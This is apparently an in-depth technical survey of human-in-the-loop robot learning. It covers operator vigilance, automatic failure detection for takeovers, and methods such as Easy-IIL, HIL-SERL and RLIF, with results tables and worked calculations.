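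The experiment in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) comes closest to supervising a robot that hardly ever fails, because the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group handled tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together in a flight simulator. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual monitoring task. In the first and third groups, more people noticed the failure when it happened in the first 10 minutes than when it happened in the last 10. The group that only monitored the engines detected it equally well in both periods.

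Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found that people whose only job was monitoring were very good at detecting failures. When people had other tasks as well, after about 20 minutes they were much worse at catching the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied.

Watching is not easy, even when the operator does nothing else. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and only had to look out for hazards. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. Perhaps a monotonous road holds attention less well than an engine display. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when they supervised the car than when they drove it.

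The work in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) is more like supervising a robot fleet. For two hours, 131 students handled a queue of requests from four simulated drones, at about two tasks a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, they checked whether the software had correctly told enemy tanks from friendly ones. In the group with the less reliable software, the students' accuracy held steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the session was nearly over. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software, but even that was wrong 13% of the time, so the study did not test rare failures.

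Some results are more reassuring. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. People responded more slowly after a long quiet spell, but neither their accuracy nor their speed got worse over the session. However, they had a break halfway through, and the analysis left out the roughly 10% of events to which people did not respond at all, which are the events that matter most for a robot's supervisor.

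None of these experiments involved robot arms, so they don't show how many minutes a robot operator should work before taking a break. Early in training, frequent failures keep the operator busy. The danger is greater later, when failures are rare and the operator has come to trust the robot. The flight-simulator results also matter for robot-gated systems, because an operator who is busy with other work is less likely to notice a failure that the software misses.

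### AutoIntervene and ARMADA

AutoIntervene, the August 2026 system that Tang and Zhi tested on a two-armed robot, keeps a memory of all the recordings used to train the policy. Five times a second, it checks whether the camera images resemble any stored moment and whether the policy's planned movements resemble what happened next in those recordings. If either check fails twice in a row, it gives the operator control.

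While the policy is in control, the search covers only the current and upcoming stages of the task. A robot that keeps repeating a failed grasp therefore runs out of matching recordings, which also triggers a takeover. In a test with a lowered object that the robot could not grasp, this feature raised the share of failures caught from 30% to 100%. During a takeover, the search covers the whole task, because the operator may have completed a stage by hand.

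As in ThriftyDAgger, returning control takes stronger evidence than taking it away. Tang and Zhi set the limits using six held-out successful demonstrations per task. A takeover starts when a score falls in the worst 5% of scores from those demonstrations, and control returns only when the scores are outside the worst 30%.

These are the averages over seven real tasks, after two rounds of corrections:

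| Training data | Success | Added operator control per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Corrections, operator decides when to switch | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Corrections, AutoIntervene decides | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi suggest that operators tend to keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds recordings of things the policy can already do. But letting operators choose the timing themselves gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks. AutoIntervene reduces the time operators spend steering, but the reported times don't include watching, and there is no evidence yet that it reduces that too. It hands over control within half a second and has no queue, so the operator presumably has to stay at the leader arms the whole time.

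Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, do let people leave the robots alone. When their detector, FLOAT, suspects a failure, the robot's request joins a queue and the system assigns it to the next free operator. FLOAT compares the whole run so far with each demonstration. Its score is

$$\lambda=\min_n \sum_{i,j}\mu^{(n)}_{ij}\,c\bigl(e^{(n)}_i,b_j\bigr),$$

where $c$ measures how different moment $i$ of demonstration $n$ looks to the policy from moment $j$ of the current run, and $\mu^{(n)}$ is the cheapest way of matching up the two sequences. A high score means that the run resembles none of the demonstrations. The threshold comes from the scores of successful runs.

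Steering the robot cannot undo many failures, such as a cup of marbles tipped over on the table. ARMADA therefore moves the robot back to the last point where its score was no more than a fifth of the current one, while a person puts the objects back. Over three rounds on four real tasks, the average success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA's rate started higher because of the rewinding. Much of the advantage seems to come from rewinding, since the policies improved noticeably less without it.

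In a towel-folding test, three robots working in parallel produced more than twice as much intervention data in 20 minutes as a single robot. This kept the operator busier, which Yu and colleagues count as a success. That makes sense for collecting data quickly, but an operator supervising a fleet can end up spending hours steering and tidying up instead of watching.

### Missed and false alarms

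A false alarm costs the operator an interruption, and a missed alarm costs whatever the failure costs. If $p$ is the probability that the robot is failing, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss, it is worth calling the operator when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

ThriftyDAgger's budget does not account for how long a missed failure takes to fix. Suppose a false alarm wastes 30 seconds. If a missed failure means five minutes of picking up marbles, the system should call for help as soon as the probability of failure exceeds 9%. If it means 30 seconds of straightening a towel, the system can wait until the probability reaches 50%.

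As a robot improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the calls to the operator. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% for FLOAT over four tasks, but a more detailed comparison gives only 80% for hanging a mug on a holder. Combined with the 94.5% for pouring marbles, that result would keep the average below 94% even if the other two tasks were perfect. On the mug task, FLOAT caught 78% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful ones. If a robot with that detector failed in 5 of 100 runs, the operator would get about 21 calls, 17 of them unnecessary, and one failure would go unnoticed. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but eventually succeeded. Alarms can also come late, because FLOAT reacts only once a run has drifted away from the demonstrations.

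Detectors can also do much worse outside the conditions their developers chose. Tang and Zhi compared AutoIntervene with their own adaptations of two earlier methods on opening a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 cm so that the grasp would fail, and in ten others they left the robot alone. AutoIntervene caught all ten failures without a false alarm. LazyDAgger caught four failures and interrupted eight of the ten normal runs. It then never returned control to the robot, because the policy's actions kept differing from the operator's recovery movements. This was a small test of one stage of one task, run by AutoIntervene's developers. But LazyDAgger had also done poorly in the ThriftyDAgger experiments, where only 11 of its 20 runs succeeded with a person on call after training, compared with all 20 for both ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger.

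In Sirius, the operator decides when to take over, so the system doesn't rely on software to notice every failure. This requires constant watching and works only while the operator stays alert. Sirius's successor, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, predicts how the next few moments will look and alerts the operator if they resemble past failures or are unfamiliar. The operator then watches and decides whether to take over, so a false alarm draws the operator's attention but doesn't interrupt the robot. A person still has to watch every run in the first round, because the failure detector learns from the moments just before that person's takeovers.

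## Easy-IIL: handing most corrections to an assistant program

ThriftyDAgger reduces the time an operator spends watching, but steering is also a burden, most clearly for people who do it for a full shift.

### A day at the controls

Fernando Flores, a robot pilot at the San Francisco startup Encord, may spend an entire eight-hour workday making robot arms pour coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. After each pour, he checks for spills, pours the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. If the robot spills, he deletes the attempt. He said the repetition can cause some discomfort but becomes second nature.

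Tan Ning, who studied education, has a similar job in Qingdao, China. *I Am the Robots' Class Teacher* (*Workers' Daily*, 2026) describes how she puts on a virtual-reality headset and repeats one movement, such as picking up a water bottle, 1,000 times. Her hand goes from sore to numb, and after several thousand recordings in a day her fingers stay half bent. She is also proud of having taught a robot something.

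Much of this effort produces no usable data. According to *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*, a trainer in Hubei gets only about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating attempts.

The equipment also limits how long people can work. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) timed how long operators worked before reporting discomfort. The average was 62 minutes with an ordinary screen and 19 minutes with a VR headset. The headset average comes from only seven sessions and excludes two that lasted 3 and 8 minutes. Including them would lower it to about 16 minutes.

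All these people record demonstrations, whereas takeover work is mostly waiting. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that around 60 people in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month monitoring robots that restock shops in Tokyo and stepping in when something goes wrong, about 4% of the time. When a robot drops a can, for example, a worker may put on a headset and use joysticks to help it recover, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*.

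The reports of sore hands are therefore weak evidence about takeover work, where operators steer only in short bursts. But most methods that learn from takeovers also need initial demonstrations, which somebody has to record. Easy-IIL (IIL stands for interactive imitation learning), published in March 2026, uses a program for most of the demonstrations and corrections.

### Thirty runs from one demonstration

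Some programs can repeat a task after a single demonstration. They find the object, work out how far it has moved and adjust the recorded path to match. These *model-based* programs do well with very little data, but policies that go straight from camera images to actions usually overtake them as the amount of data grows. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model-based program, called the *assistant*, to teach an image-to-action policy.

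A person performs the task once and divides the recording into stages. Within each stage, the person also marks which part crosses open space and which part is a bottleneck, close to the target object or touching it. On a new attempt, the assistant picks out the object in the camera image and matches points on it to the same points in the demonstration. With depth readings for those points, it can calculate the shift and rotation $T$ that carry the object from its old position to its new one. Each recorded gripper pose $P_k$ then becomes

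$$P'_k = T\,P_k .$$

If a cup now stands 10 cm further to the right, the gripper's path around it also moves 10 cm to the right. If the cup has turned, the path turns with it. In open space, the assistant moves the arm in a straight line to the start of the next bottleneck instead of following the recorded path. If the arm strays too far off course, the assistant plans a new path from the arm's current position.

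In the main experiments, the person gave one demonstration and the assistant added nine. These ten runs trained a first version of the policy, the *novice*. Four rounds of five runs followed, with retraining after each round. The novice and the assistant shared control, and the person stepped in only when the task was about to fail. At each step, the robot carried out

$$a = h\,a_H + (1-h)\bigl[g\,a_A + (1-g)\,a_N\bigr],$$

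where $a_H$, $a_A$ and $a_N$ are the actions of the human, the assistant and the novice. The person sets $h$ to 1 by taking over. Otherwise $g$ decides between the two programs.

### Sharing control without spoiling the data

In open space, $g$ depends on a random draw, like the coin toss in DAgger. The assistant's chance of controlling the arm is $0.7^i$ in round $i$, so it falls from 70% in the first round to 24% in the fourth. Controls that respond only some of the time can make a person steer worse, but the assistant computes each movement from the arm's current position, however the arm got there.

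The novice plans a short sequence of actions at a time, called an *action chunk*, and each training example covers eight consecutive actions. Training ignores everything the novice did, so a new draw at every step would leave gaps in nearly all the examples. Easy-IIL therefore makes a new draw only once every eight actions. In the second round, where the assistant's chance is 49%, it drives for all eight steps 49% of the time, compared with 0.3% if there were a draw at every step.

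Easy-IIL also adds random noise to the novice's actions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The noise pushes the arm into a wider range of positions, and the assistant then demonstrates how to recover from them. Easy-IIL adds no noise while the assistant or the person is controlling the arm, whereas in LazyDAgger the person has to steer despite the noise. The noisy actions are not used for training.

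Finally, the novice is not allowed to control the robot inside a bottleneck. This prevents many failures, but the novice also never makes its own mistakes there, so the data Easy-IIL collects in bottlenecks contain no corrections of them and are closer to extra demonstrations. IWR is based on nearly the opposite idea, that corrections are most valuable at bottlenecks.

Zhang and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time in two simulated tasks. Success fell each time, and letting the novice act in the bottlenecks also gave the person much more work. At least on these tasks, clean examples of the difficult part seem more useful than corrections of the novice's mistakes. The exact settings mattered little. With chunks of 4, 8 or 12 actions, success stayed between 88.9% and 90.0% on one task and between 83.3% and 86.1% on the other. A single participant provided the human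 input for all these tests, which used three random seeds.

### Similar success with far less steering

Ten people aged 20 to 27 used a keyboard to supervise the two simulated tasks. In one, the robot dropped a basketball through a hoop. In the other, it put a chicken leg in a saucepan and then put the lid on the pan. Five of the ten also used a GELLO leader arm to supervise a real Franka arm as it hung a cup on a holder and shut a toy duck in a cooker. Everyone used Easy-IIL, HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius, in random order.

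Success rates with Easy-IIL differed from the other three methods by less than 4% on average, while the human share of the recorded actions was nine to ten times lower. After the first ten runs, the Easy-IIL policy succeeded in 77.8% of basketball attempts and 65.0% of chicken attempts, compared with 74.4% and 68.3% for the best of the other methods. The person had supplied 4.6% and 2.8% of the actions in those runs, instead of all of them.

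Those shares overstate the saving. The person still performed one run in ten, which would be 10% of the actions if all the runs were equally long. A share of 4.6% means the assistant's runs must have contained, on average, more than twice as many actions as the person's, and a share of 2.8% means nearly four times as many. The human share of actions can therefore fall by more than the time the person spends steering.

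Zhang and colleagues also compared the assistant with the policy it helped to train. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Assistant alone | Policy after 30 runs | After 50 runs | After 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Chicken | 88.9 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 94.4 |

After 30 runs, the number used in the main experiments, the policy was no better than the assistant program. Anyone who needed only these two tasks done could have used the assistant without training a policy. After 80 runs, the policy was ahead by about 6 points on both tasks. One likely reason is that a person rescued the assistant's failing runs, so the policy learned from better recordings than the assistant could have made alone.

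A large pretrained policy would have been a poor substitute for the assistant, because a person would have had to rescue about half of its runs. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA, on five demonstrations, and it succeeded in 59.4% of basketball attempts and 47.8% of chicken attempts.

### How heavy the work felt

After using each method, participants filled in the raw NASA-TLX, here with scales from 0 to 100. These are the average scores, where lower means less work:

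| Task | People | Best of the other methods | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 10 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken | 10 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup | 5 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Duck | 5 | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The scores fell by more than half on every task, which is a very large difference for this questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues report $p<0.01$ from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two scores. A $p$-value that low is possible with ten people but not with five. Even if all five found Easy-IIL easier, the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. The real-robot tasks could reach $p<0.01$ only if the test combined several ratings from the same person, and those ratings would not be independent. The size of the differences is better evidence than the $p$-value.

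### More watching, and a fallible teacher

With the other methods, a person performs ten demonstrations and then watches 20 runs, ready to take over. With Easy-IIL, the person performs one and watches 29, and the assistant's runs seem to be long. The person therefore steers less but watches more, and watching is the part of the job that ThriftyDAgger tries to remove. Participants clearly preferred Easy-IIL over the course of 30 runs, but they might feel differently by the end of a shift. Zhang and colleagues present Easy-IIL as a complement to software that calls the operator, and combining the two seems sensible, though they did not try it.

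The assistant also limits which tasks the method can handle. It needs to find the object and match enough points on it, which is difficult if the object is transparent or has no visible texture. A single shift and rotation can describe how a cup has moved but not how a towel has crumpled, so the method probably can't fold laundry. The straight path through open space works only if nothing is in the way. Tasks that require pressing, such as working the hand-sanitiser pump described earlier, may also be difficult because the assistant replays positions.

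When the assistant makes a mistake, part of it ends up in the data. In one run that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the assistant approached a cup at a skewed angle and the person had to take over to pick it up properly. Training gives full weight to the assistant's actions, including those just before the takeover. Sirius discards such actions when a robot's policy produces them. The same rule would be easy to add here, because only the person's takeovers signal that something has gone wrong. The assistant's turns begin at random or at the edge of a bottleneck, regardless of how well the novice is doing.

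### Does fatigue spoil the data?

Zhang and colleagues suggest in their introduction that heavy workloads may tire operators and so lower the quality of the data. They do not test this or compare recordings from early and late in a session. If anything, their results count against a strong effect over 30 runs, because people using the other methods supplied nine to ten times as large a share of the actions as those using Easy-IIL, and the resulting policies were about as good. However, flaws in the assistant's data could have lowered Easy-IIL's results too, hiding any harm from fatigue in the other methods.

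Fatigue matters only if tired operators steer worse and policies copy the worse steering. There is good evidence that policies copy inefficient movements. The Maniformer team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, replacing up to 80% of them with demonstrations that contained pauses and detours. The policies smoothed out over half of the added jerkiness but kept about 90% of the added distance. The robot took 32.6 seconds to finish when trained on the most contaminated data, compared with 25.3 seconds when trained on clean data. However, the team attributes such detours to awkward equipment and delays, and did not study fatigue.

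It is less clear that tired people steer worse. In *Effects of caffeine and blue-enriched light on spare visual attention* (Liu, Galvan-Garza and colleagues, 2023), 16 people who were short of sleep operated a simulator of the International Space Station's robot arm in six-hour sessions. Their performance with the arm did not decline, but they became slower to respond to a second visual signal as each session went on. Each arm task lasted ten minutes at most, which may have been too short to reveal a decline. If robot trainers tire in the same way, their corrections might stay accurate but start later. Delayed takeovers produced worse policies in the simulated-humanoid study described earlier.

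Practice makes fatigue hard to measure because it improves performance while fatigue worsens it. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of operators took a median of 81 seconds to flip an object over in the first block of a session and 39 seconds in the fourth. Six of the Maniformer team's operators improved over five to seven weeks, from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. Operators also differ a great deal from one another, as the three in *I3L* did.

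A fair test would therefore use experienced operators and compare each one's corrections at different times. They could correct the same unchanged policy in the first and last hour of a full shift, and the researchers could train one policy on each set of corrections.

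## HIL-SERL: corrections during reinforcement learning

A policy that copies its operator also copies the operator's faults, as when the Maniformer team's policies copied detours. Teegavarapu and colleagues, whose study the next section covers, found that 30% to 48% of operators' corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do.

In reinforcement learning, a correction only has to bring the robot to a state from which it can find the reward, so it doesn't have to be the best action. The robot may later discover a faster way than the operator's.

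HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) uses human corrections during reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues describe the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which *Science Robotics* published in 2025.

### How a correction becomes a value

Each recorded step consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. Training moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

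$$y = r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi_\theta(s').$$

The action $a$ may come from the robot or the operator, but $a'$ is always the action the current policy would take next. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q$, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore. Neither step trains the policy to copy the operator. Corrections help because they give the critic examples of routes to the reward that the robot might never have found alone.

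The discount factor $\gamma$ also favours speed. Luo and colleagues used $\gamma=0.97$ and 10 actions per second for inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard. The HG-DAgger policy took 8.3 seconds on average, and a reward that arrives after that time is worth $0.97^{83}\approx 0.08$ at the start of the run. The HIL-SERL policy took 4.8 seconds on average, which makes the reward worth $0.97^{48}\approx 0.23$. Nothing comparable in behavioural cloning favours faster insertion.

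The reward comes from an image classifier. Before training, a person controls the robot and clicks a button on the SpaceMouse when the task is complete. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure are usually enough, and collecting them takes around five minutes. The reward is 1 when the classifier recognises success and 0 otherwise.

### Two replay buffers

The operator can take over with the SpaceMouse at any time. One program moves the robot while a second trains the policy and regularly sends the first an updated version. The operator therefore doesn't have to wait for the end of a round to see whether a correction helped.

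Training draws its samples from two stores of data, called *replay buffers*. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the RL buffer collects data during training. Corrections go into both buffers, but the robot's own actions go only into the RL buffer. These include the actions just before a takeover, which Sirius gives no weight. A critic can use them because it can learn that they don't lead to success.

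Half of every training batch comes from each buffer. In an invented example, the robot has run for 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them under the operator's control:

| Data | Demonstration buffer | RL buffer | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 0 | 33% |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22% |
| Robot's own actions | 0 | 9,000 | 45% |

If the data were in a single pool without duplicates, corrections would make up only 8% of the samples. IWR also splits its training samples evenly, but between human and robot actions.

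A robot that explores at random can damage a motherboard, so the controller limits how far the arm's target position can be from its actual position. This limits how hard the arm can push.

### Results on assembly tasks

Luo and colleagues trained robots to assemble parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, among other tasks. For comparison, they trained HG-DAgger policies with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. These are some of the results, with 100 trials per task:

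| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per run, HG-DAgger | Time per run, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
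| Mounting a dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task. The paper reports an average of 49.7% for imitation learning, but that includes two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, for which the team used plain behavior cloning because takeovers were impractical. On the other ten, all trained with HG-DAgger, the average is 54.2%. A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but the gap between HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger is far too large to be chance.

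However, HG-DAgger is a modest baseline. IWR and Sirius both outperformed it in their developers' tests, and Luo and colleagues did not compare HIL-SERL with either.

With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same reinforcement learning method succeeded in 48% of memory-card trials and never mounted the dashboard part, but it flipped the object every time. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movement in response to contact, and less for a single fast motion that it can refine by repetition. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every trial of all three tasks.

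During HIL-SERL training, the intervention rate fell to zero. The operator's takeovers were long at first and became short later, while the HG-DAgger policies kept needing help. The project page describes the operator as gradually reducing the number of takeovers, but the final trials without an operator confirm that the robot no longer needed them.

The operator's total time is still considerable. The memory-card task took 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of robot movement, in a 90-minute session. Resets, pauses and computation took up the rest. During the six hours of training on the timing belt, a person also had to reset the parts by hand between attempts.

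Each policy is also narrow. The memory-card robot's starting positions varied by 4 cm and 6°, and the team did not test its policies in unstructured surroundings. Each new task requires training from scratch, and Luo and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks. To assemble the shelf and the motherboard, they trained a separate policy for each part and linked the policies with scripted movements.

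### Why a long rescue can mislead the critic

Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They also warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, because this leads the critic to overestimate how well the robot is doing and can make training unstable.

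A toy calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose the robot is holding a memory card above its slot and can either keep it straight or tilt it. After keeping it straight, the policy succeeds half the time, 30 steps later. After tilting it, the policy succeeds one time in ten, also 30 steps later. With $\gamma=0.97$, a certain success 30 steps away is worth $0.97^{30}\approx 0.40$. The correct values are therefore

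$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(\text{straight}) &= 0.97\times 0.5\times 0.40\approx 0.19,\\
Q(\text{tilt}) &= 0.97\times 0.1\times 0.40\approx 0.04.
\end{aligned}
$$

Now suppose that whenever the robot tilts the card, the operator takes over and completes the insertion in 30 steps. The critic correctly learns that the operator's first action is worth 0.40. But the tilt's value is calculated from the value of the *policy's* next action, and the data contain no examples of the policy acting with a tilted card. The critic has to extrapolate from the nearest examples, which are all the operator's. If its estimate is 0.40, the tilt gets a value of $0.97\times 0.40\approx 0.39$, twice that of keeping the card straight, so the policy will learn to tilt the card.

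If the operator only straightens the card and lets go, the policy has to insert it. It will fail half the time, so the value of the operator's action falls to about 0.20. The value of tilting the card is then 0.19, no more than that of keeping it straight. This estimate is still too high for a robot working alone, but it no longer favors the mistake. As training goes on, the RL buffer also fills with the robot's own attempts to recover, so the value estimates rely less on guesswork. This may be why the danger is greatest at the start.

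The advice is hard to follow early in training, because the policy may be unable to do anything useful after a short correction. Luo and colleagues themselves used long takeovers at first, then made them shorter and less frequent as the policy improved. An operator used to Sirius would have to change habits, since Sirius relies on the operator to rescue every failing run.

### RLIF: learning only from the fact of a takeover

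HIL-SERL needs a reward for the task and benefits from competent corrections. An earlier method by the same lead author, *RLIF* (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), can work without either. It is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

RLIF therefore gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The operator seldom interrupts a policy that maximises this reward. Training also uses the operator's movements, but only as experience, so they can be clumsy.

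EIL marks a fixed window of actions before a takeover as bad, whereas the critic in RLIF propagates the takeover penalty to earlier actions without needing a fixed window. With $\gamma=0.97$, an action that always leads to a takeover 20 steps later gets a value of $-0.97^{20}\approx -0.54$.

RLIF depends on the operator's timing. For their analysis, Luo, Dong and colleagues assume that the probability of a takeover is

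$$
P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=
\begin{cases}
\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_H)>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_R)+\delta,\\
1-\beta & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the human's and the robot's actions. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ stands for the operator's judgement of what is good, and $\delta$ for how much worse the robot's action has to be before the operator reacts. With $\beta=0.95$, the operator steps in 95% of the time when they should and 5% of the time when they shouldn't. The operator's judgement can be much better than their steering, as with a football fan who can spot a bad pass but couldn't play a better one.

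They tested this in simulation, with programs as the experts. These are the results with the weakest experts, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Task | Expert's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers at random | RLIF, takeovers based on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 64.0 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 11.9 | 19.1 | 102.9 |
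| Hopping | about 15 | 25.2 | 75.1 | 108.0 |

The robots ended up far better than the simulated experts who corrected them. But those experts had an unusual advantage, because a separate value function determined when they intervened, so their timing could be much better than their steering. A real person who steers badly because they don't understand the task would probably also step in at the wrong moments. When Luo, Dong and colleagues made the value function worse, the policies got worse too.

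In a test with a human operator using a SpaceMouse, a real arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, the robot reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. This task suits RLIF because it is hard to write a reward for "unfolded".

A robot trained only to avoid takeovers could learn to do nothing, much as the simulated lunar lander learned never to land. RLIF prevents this only if the operator treats stalling as a mistake. Operators apparently do, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls. But because they wait for a stall, the penalty comes some time after the mistake that caused it, and the critic needs more examples to link the two.

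### Res-HIL, ReF-HIL and OHP-RL

Three methods from 2026 learn more from each takeover than HIL-SERL does. All three use a SpaceMouse and add some form of guidance towards the operator's actions.

Res-HIL learns small adjustments to a policy that already works some of the time. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, train a base policy on 20 demonstrations and freeze it. A second network then adds a *residual*, so the robot carries out

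$$a=a^{\text{base}}+a^{\text{res}}.$$

The residual starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the base policy. If the base policy would move 2 mm left and the operator moves 1 mm right, the residual learns to add 3 mm to the right. Res-HIL also subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards of the last three actions before a takeover, starting with the latest. At 7 actions per second, this covers less than half a second, so the penalty will often miss the original mistake if the operator reacts slowly. Even so, removing the penalty lowered success on an easy peg task from 100% after 8 minutes to 92% after 30 minutes. Training without copying human actions lowered it to 20%.

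*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Luo from the one behind HIL-SERL) trains a separate critic on human successes and on runs that ended in a state the operator marked as unrecoverable. In situations from the successful human data, training penalises the main critic if it values the reference action below the separate critic's estimate. The method also requires up to ten robot actions before each takeover to rank below the reference action. This allows it to learn from long rescues, because the robot's earlier mistakes aren't credited with the operator's success.

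ReF-HIL also puts a "fence" around actions similar to the operator's. The policy can search for better actions inside the fence, but training pushes it back if it goes outside. In a cable-routing test, the robot reached 90% success after about 70 minutes. With an added penalty for differing from the reference action inside the fence, it reached only 45%. On a gear-assembly task, however, success was higher without the fence (100%) than with it (95%).

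In OHP-RL, a takeover counts as a preference for the operator's action over the robot's. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, pull the policy towards the first and push it away from the second. The strength of this guidance depends on the situation, and its target during takeovers is

$$\beta=\sigma\bigl(Q(s,a_H)-Q(s,a_\pi)\bigr),$$

where $a_\pi$ is what the policy would do now and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As the policy's own action catches up with the operator's, the guidance weakens. It doesn't disappear, since equal values still give 0.5.

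This makes OHP-RL more tolerant of rough corrections. In one test on moving a sandbag, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52% when the operator steered the robot away from danger without bringing it closer to the goal. The success rate of SiLRI, which relies more on copying, fell from 66% to 30%.

All three teams compared their method with HIL-SERL on real robots. These are the final success rates, in per cent:

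| New method | Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-HIL | Peg in hole, easy | – | 100 | 100 |
| | Peg in hole, hard | – | 94 | 96 |
| | Inserting a vent lid | – | 84 | 100 |
| | Routing a cable, two cameras | – | 0 | 88 |
| | Routing a cable, three cameras | – | 0 | 100 |
| ReF-HIL | Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7 | 16.7 | 100 |
| | Unscrewing a cap | 76.7 | 1.7 | 100 |
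| | Assembling gears | 38.3 | 6.7 | 95.0 |
| | Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0 | 0 | 91.7 |
| | Routing a two-branched cable | 5.0 | 0 | 95.0 |
| OHP-RL | Pressing a bell | 64 | 98 | 100 |
| | Pushing a ball | 26 | 36 | 70 |
| | Moving a sandbag | 12 | 16 | 68 |

### How a perfect record turns into zero

Training time probably explains much of the difference between these results and HIL-SERL's original ones. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 for the others, while HIL-SERL's developers trained for one to six hours. On the hard peg task, HIL-SERL succeeded in 30% of trials after 10 minutes and 94% by the end of training. ReF-HIL took 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success, so its comparisons were probably also short by HIL-SERL's standards. Picking up and inserting a plug is similar to the USB task, which HIL-SERL took two and a half hours to master.

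The cable tasks are also longer than HIL-SERL's usual ones. In Res-HIL's version, the robot must lead the cable around an obstacle and then plug it in, and it receives the task reward only at the end. HIL-SERL's developers would perhaps have split this into two policies. Res-HIL starts with a base policy that already succeeds in 46% of trials with two cameras and 70% with three, so its robot often reaches the reward from the beginning. None of this proves that HIL-SERL would solve the cable tasks with more time.

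Iavorskaia and colleagues returned control as soon as the robot could recover, which fits HIL-SERL's advice. In ReF-HIL's procedure, the operator may instead continue until the task is complete. If the operators also did this while training HIL-SERL, they were making the long rescues that its developers warn against. This could also help explain why HIL-SERL did so badly even at pushing a block, where HG-DAgger reached 86.7%.

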